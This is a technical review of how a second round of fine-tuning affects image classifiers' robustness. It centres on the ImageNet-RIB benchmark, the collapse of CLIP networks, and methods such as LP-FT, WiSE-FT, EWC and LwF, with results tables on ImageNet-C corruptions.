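Hwang and colleagues built ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark) to measure how a second round of fine-tuning changes a network's accuracy on other images. It consists of eight datasets normally used only for testing: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Cartoon, ImageNet-Drawing and ImageNet-C. The researchers fine-tune a network on one of the eight, test it on the other seven, and repeat this with each dataset as the training set.

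The robustness improvement (RI) after fine-tuning on dataset $i$ is the average change in accuracy on the others:

$$\mathrm{RI}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\mathrm{pre}}^{(j)}\right)$$

Here $n$ is 8, $A_i^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on dataset $j$ after fine-tuning on dataset $i$, and $A_{\mathrm{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on dataset $j$ before fine-tuning. The mRI is the mean of the eight RI values. A negative mRI means the network became less accurate on average.

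In the main comparison, every network had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k and kept its 1,000-class output layer. The second round of fine-tuning lasted ten passes over the new dataset, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.001. The table shows the results for ViT-B/16.

| Pretraining | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | mRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k with AugReg | 42.7% | 44.0% | +1.3 |
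| ImageNet-21k | 50.1% | 50.0% | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-21k with AugReg | 57.8% | 52.3% | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's 400 million captioned images | 60.6% | 22.6% | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B | 61.5% | 23.4% | −38.1 |

The two networks pretrained on captioned images were the most accurate before the second round and the least accurate after it. Hwang and colleagues stress that they saw this collapse in accuracy only in CLIP networks, including those already fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, and not in the supervised networks. The largest labelled dataset in the benchmark is ImageNet-21k, so the results do not show what would happen to networks pretrained on JFT-300M or Instagram hashtags.

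The 5.5-point loss for ImageNet-21k with AugReg is unusually large for networks pretrained this way. Among the others, ViT-B/32 lost 0.1 points, ViT-L/16 lost 2.1, and two small transformers lost 2.3 and 2.9. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k lost 5.2. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k therefore doesn't seem to make networks especially prone to this loss.

### Accuracy on ImageNet-C

Plain ImageNet-21k had an mRI of −0.1 despite a loss of accuracy on corrupted images. ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing share their source photographs, so a network fine-tuned on ImageNet-C has already been trained on labelled versions of the pictures in the other two. Its accuracy rose by 23.8 points on ImageNet-Cartoon and 28.8 on ImageNet-Drawing but fell by an average of 4.6 on the remaining five datasets, yet the RI was still +4.2.

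The appendix to the study gives accuracy on ImageNet-C itself after fine-tuning on each of the other datasets. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

| Dataset for the second round | ImageNet-1k with AugReg | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-21k with AugReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 58.3% | 66.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 57.4% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 53.5% | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 52.0% | 52.9% | 55.7% |
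| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.8% | 55.5% | 54.8% |
| ObjectNet | 52.3% | 52.8% | 54.9% |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | 51.3% | 52.9% | 61.5% |
| ImageNet-Drawing | 56.0% | 55.3% | 59.9% |
| **Average of the seven** | **53.8%** | **54.7%** | **58.2%** |

The plain ImageNet-21k network lost 3.6 points on average, and the one with AugReg lost 8.3. Between the two AugReg networks, the lead from ImageNet-21k pretraining shrank from 10.5 points to about 4.5.

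Most of this seems to be a general loss of accuracy rather than a specific loss of robustness to corruptions, since clean accuracy fell too. Leaving out ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing, whose pictures come from the validation set, the plain ImageNet-21k network lost an average of 3.3 points on clean images and 3.4 on ImageNet-C. With AugReg, the losses were 8.1 and 9.3 points. The slope of 1.25 found earlier for ResNets applies on the logit scale, where a fall of 1 point from 80% equals a fall of about 1.5 points from 60%. Given that slope, the falls in clean accuracy predict losses on ImageNet-C of about 6 and 16 points, so both networks lost less than expected.

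Classes missing from the fine-tuning dataset may explain some of the general loss. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so fine-tuning on them may teach a network to favour those classes. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mai and colleagues, which found that the accuracy lost on absent classes mostly reflects poorly calibrated output scores rather than damaged features. Adjusting the scores afterwards recovered much of the lost accuracy. But missing classes cannot explain all of the loss, because ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes and fine-tuning on it still lowered the plain network's clean accuracy by 3 points.

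### Individual corruptions

The second round of fine-tuning reduced accuracy most under noise. The table groups the 15 corruption types and averages the plain ImageNet-21k network's results over the seven fine-tuning datasets.

| Corruption group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 53.7% | 46.5% | −7.2 |
| Blur | 54.5% | 51.1% | −3.4 |
| Weather | 59.8% | 57.8% | −2.0 |
| Digital | 64.3% | 61.6% | −2.7 |

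Outside the noise group, accuracy fell most on elastic distortion, by about 5 points, and barely changed on images with altered contrast. Noise was also among the corruptions where ResNet-50 gained most from ImageNet-21k pretraining. Robustness to noise may therefore be easy both to gain and to lose, although the two results come from different architectures.

The pattern also depended on the dataset:

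- Fine-tuning on ImageNet-Cartoon lowered accuracy under impulse noise from 53% to 39%.
- Fine-tuning on ImageNetV2 lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points on each kind of noise but raised it by 4 to 5 points on defocus blur, fog and contrast.
- Fine-tuning on ImageNet-Drawing raised accuracy on frost by 5 points and lowered it on defocus and zoom blur by 8.

A user who knows which corruptions to expect should therefore test for them separately, because an average can hide large changes in both directions.

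### Fine-tuning on the validation photographs

The datasets in the benchmark differ from ordinary photographs in style or difficulty, which might itself cause the collapse. To check, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on the 50,000 unaltered ImageNet validation photographs. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Pretraining of ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C | ImageNetV2 |
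|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k with AugReg | +3.5 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-21k | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-21k with AugReg | +3.2 | −3.4 |
| OpenAI's captioned images | −16.9 | −15.8 |
| LAION-2B | −21.2 | −16.2 |

The networks pretrained on captioned images lost a lot of accuracy even on these ordinary photographs, so an unusual style is not the main cause.

The supervised networks' gains on ImageNet-C are misleading, because ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the same 50,000 photographs whose correct labels the networks had just learned. ImageNetV2 is a fairer check, since its photographs are new but were collected in the same way. On ImageNetV2, the plain ImageNet-21k network hardly changed and the one with AugReg got worse. On corrupted versions of new photographs, the gains would probably be smaller and might disappear.

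The networks had already seen the validation photographs, but this helped surprisingly little when the photographs were corrupted. After fine-tuning, the AugReg network pretrained on ImageNet-21k correctly labelled 99.9% of the clean photographs but only 69.7% of the corrupted copies. The LAION-2B network's accuracy fell by 21.2 percentage points even though it had seen the photographs too, so the drop could be even larger on corrupted versions of new photographs.

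### Training settings and the collapse of CLIP networks

The size of the collapse depends on the optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates) and the learning rate. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B network's mRI was −4.8 instead of −38.1, and the network still reached 99.7% accuracy on the new datasets' training images. The supervised networks stayed within 3 points of zero under these settings, so the CLIP networks still lost the most, but by a much smaller margin.

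Supervised networks can also collapse when fine-tuned with poor settings. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.001, the two supervised networks tested lost 30.5 and 49.2 points. The contrast between supervised and CLIP networks therefore holds for only some common settings.

Lowering the learning rate is not enough by itself to preserve robustness. With SGD, rates as low as 0.00005 slowed the LAION-2B network's decline, but its mRI was still far below −5.5 once it had fitted the new dataset.

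The amount of pretraining data also matters among CLIP networks. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned three ViT-B/32 zero-shot classifiers without first training them on ImageNet-1k. The mRI was −7.3 for the network pretrained on 100 million LAION images, −23.8 for 400 million and −33.0 for 2 billion. The network pretrained on 100 million images had the lowest average accuracy before fine-tuning and the highest afterwards, at about 31%, compared with 19% for 400 million and 16% for 2 billion.

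The size of the new dataset also seems to matter. Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet-1k raised CLIP networks' accuracy on ImageNet-C by 16 to 24 points. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B network on a small number of ImageNet-1k training images per class, accuracy fell sharply on both clean and shifted images.

They do not know why these networks are so fragile. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the AugReg network pretrained on ImageNet-21k fitted the new datasets faster than the CLIP networks did and did not collapse. One layer in the transformer's sixth block changed unusually much, but freezing it lowered the LAION-2B network's mRI to −50.1.

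### Feature distortion and LP-FT

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) proposes one way fine-tuning can harm a network. The new output layer starts with random weights, so its first predictions are poor. Training to correct these errors changes the pretrained layers before the output layer has learned to use their features.

A small linear network shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes $f(x) = v^\top B x$, where $B$ turns the input $x$ into features and $v$ is the output layer. If training minimizes half the squared error, one step changes $B$ by

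$$\Delta B = -\eta\,(v^\top B x - y)\,v\,x^\top$$

where $y$ is the correct output and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A random $v$ usually gives a large error in the brackets, which means a large change to $B$.

The change affects inputs that resemble the training example, but for an input $x'$ with $x^\top x' = 0$, $\Delta B\,x' = 0$ and the features stay the same. Fine-tuning also fits $v$ to the changed features of the training examples, so $v$ no longer suits the unchanged features of very different inputs. Accuracy can then rise on the new task and fall on shifted images.

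The proposed remedy is LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning). The first step trains only the output layer, and the second trains the whole network. Because the output layer already works when the second step begins, the errors are smaller and the pretrained features change less. LP-FT needs about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Across ten shifted test sets, average accuracy was 59.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 66.2% with linear probing alone and 68.9% with LP-FT. These test sets did not include ImageNet-C.

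LP-FT helped less in ImageNet-RIB. It raised the mRI from −0.1 to 0.5 for plain ImageNet-21k, from −5.5 to −2.6 for ImageNet-21k with AugReg, and from −38.1 to −37.1 for LAION-2B. These networks kept their trained ImageNet-1k output layer, so a random output layer cannot have caused their loss of robustness. LP-FT may be more useful when fine-tuning on new classes requires a new output layer.

### Weight averaging, EWC and LwF

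Other methods limit how far the network moves from its pretrained state. The simplest is WiSE-FT, the weight averaging that Wortsman and colleagues proposed for CLIP. It fine-tunes the network normally, then takes a weighted average of each weight's values from before and after:

$$W_{\text{WiSE-FT}} = \alpha\,W_{\mathrm{pre}} + (1-\alpha)\,W_{\mathrm{FT}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the pretrained network, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the fine-tuned one. ImageNet-RIB uses $\alpha = 0.5$. The method produces a single network, so classifying an image takes no longer than before.

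A model soup averages the weights of several networks. The version in ImageNet-RIB averages four networks equally: the pretrained network, an ordinary fine-tuned copy, a copy trained with EWC, and a copy trained with LwF. EWC and LwF come from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the pretrained weights during fine-tuning. The penalty is larger for weights that matter more to what the network has already learned, as estimated by the Fisher information. Learning without forgetting (LwF) instead limits changes to the predictions. It trains the network both to predict the new labels and to reproduce the original network's outputs. Neither method needs the original pretraining images.

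The table compares the methods on two ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The change on ImageNet-C is an average over the other seven fine-tuning datasets. The last column gives the plain network's accuracy on ImageNet-R after training on it, which shows how closely the network fits a new dataset.

| Method | mRI, plain | mRI, AugReg | ImageNet-C change, plain | ImageNet-C change, AugReg | Fit to ImageNet-R, plain |
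|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −0.1 | −5.5 | −3.6 | −8.3 | 96.3% |
| Linear probing | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 66.4% |
| LP-FT | 0.5 | −2.6 | −2.2 | −3.7 | 96.2% |
| EWC | 1.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | −1.2 | 65.6% |
| LwF | 1.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.1 | 94.3% |
| WiSE-FT | 2.5 | 1.7 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 75.1% |
| Model soup | 2.7 | 2.2 | +0.9 | +1.0 | 78.3% |

WiSE-FT and the model soup were the only methods that raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C for both networks. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing inflate these averages because they share photographs with ImageNet-C. When these two datasets are excluded, both methods still kept average accuracy within a percentage point of its original level.

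WiSE-FT's drawback is a looser fit to the new dataset. It reached 75.1% accuracy on the ImageNet-R training pictures, compared with 47.3% before the second round of fine-tuning and 96.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. LwF offers a better compromise for the plain network, fitting ImageNet-R almost as closely as ordinary fine-tuning and losing only 0.4 points on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-R accuracies are for training pictures, so part of the closer fit may be memorization.

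The same methods were much less effective for the LAION-2B network under the original settings. Its mRI was −12.5 with EWC, −17.9 with the model soup, −21.6 with WiSE-FT and −33.9 with LwF. Linear probing did best, at −2.0. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.9 improved WiSE-FT to −2.4, but that setting keeps only a tenth of the change made by fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues chose 0.9 by looking at the test results, so the −2.4 may overstate what a user could achieve.

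### Datasets with other classes

All eight datasets in ImageNet-RIB use ImageNet classes, but people often fine-tune a network to recognize other classes. In a separate test, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP networks on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 types of car, and then measured their accuracy on ImageNet-C again.

| Pretraining of ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-C before | ImageNet-C after |
|---|---|---|
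| LAION, 100 million images | 27.3% | 20.8% |
| LAION, 400 million images | 35.1% | 5.8% |
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| LAION-2B | 41.6% | 2.9% |

The three networks with the most pretraining data almost completely lost the ability to classify ImageNet pictures. The LAION-2B network's accuracy on uncorrupted images fell from 66.6% to 6.8%, so the loss is general forgetting rather than a specific weakness to corruptions. The experiment did not measure accuracy on corrupted photographs of cars, which would matter more to someone who only wants to classify cars.

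A 2023 study by Ramanujan and colleagues did measure robustness on the new task. They pretrained networks on different data and then fine-tuned them on WILDS, a collection of tasks with realistic shifts between training and test data, such as recognizing animals in photographs from new camera locations. According to a summary by Hwang and colleagues, more pretraining images made the fine-tuned networks more robust, while greater diversity within each class had little effect. This suggests that the benefit of a larger dataset can carry over to other classes, but WILDS tests natural shifts, not synthetic corruptions.

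### Corruptions and adversarial attacks in two 2025 studies

Two later studies compared many ways of fine-tuning, but both focused on adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm searches for small changes to a picture that make the network misclassify it. Common corruptions such as noise and blur are not designed to fool a particular network, so robustness to adversarial attacks does not guarantee robustness to corruptions.

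In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods for fine-tuning a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Besides full fine-tuning and linear probing, they tested methods that update or add only a small share of the weights. For example, BitFit changes only the bias terms (constants added within each layer), and Compacter inserts small trainable modules into the network.

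On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, accuracy on clean images rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps with four of the methods, including full fine-tuning. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% after 400 steps, then fell to around 10%. BitFit best balanced the two accuracies on simple tasks, and Compacter did so on harder ones, such as telling bird species apart.

The decline did not extend to natural shifts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned networks on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested them on others, such as photographs or sketches. Accuracy on the other styles rose and then levelled off, with only a slight fall at the end. Full fine-tuning did best, with an average peak accuracy of 73%, and linear probing did worst, at 61%. Li and colleagues left corrupted images to future work. Accuracy on corrupted images could follow either pattern, although in the CIFAR-10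 experiment by Merlin and colleagues, accuracy at high severities also peaked early and then fell.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 combinations of pretrained network, training method and dataset, using six small datasets that include images of aircraft, flowers and satellite views. The tests cover clean images, three types of adversarial attack and 11 common corruptions: two kinds of noise, three kinds of blur, snow, brightness, contrast, JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic distortion.

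After 50 passes of full fine-tuning, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k (which the paper calls ImageNet-22k) ranked first, with an average accuracy of about 66% over all datasets and tests. A ConvNeXt-B with CLIP pretraining ranked fourth. When fine-tuning lasted only five passes or changed only the output layer, the top three networks were all pretrained with adversarial attacks.

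The benefit of the larger dataset again depended on network size. For the smaller ConvNeXt-T, a version pretrained only on ImageNet-1k ranked above one pretrained only on ImageNet-22k. A version trained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k was just ahead of both.

This ranking is only indirect evidence about corruptions, because common corruptions make up just one fifth of the score, while the three types of attack make up three fifths. The researchers also fine-tuned every network on adversarially altered pictures, which few of the networks discussed so far were trained on. But networks that did well on one type of test usually did well on the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8, so a ranking based only on corruptions would probably look similar.
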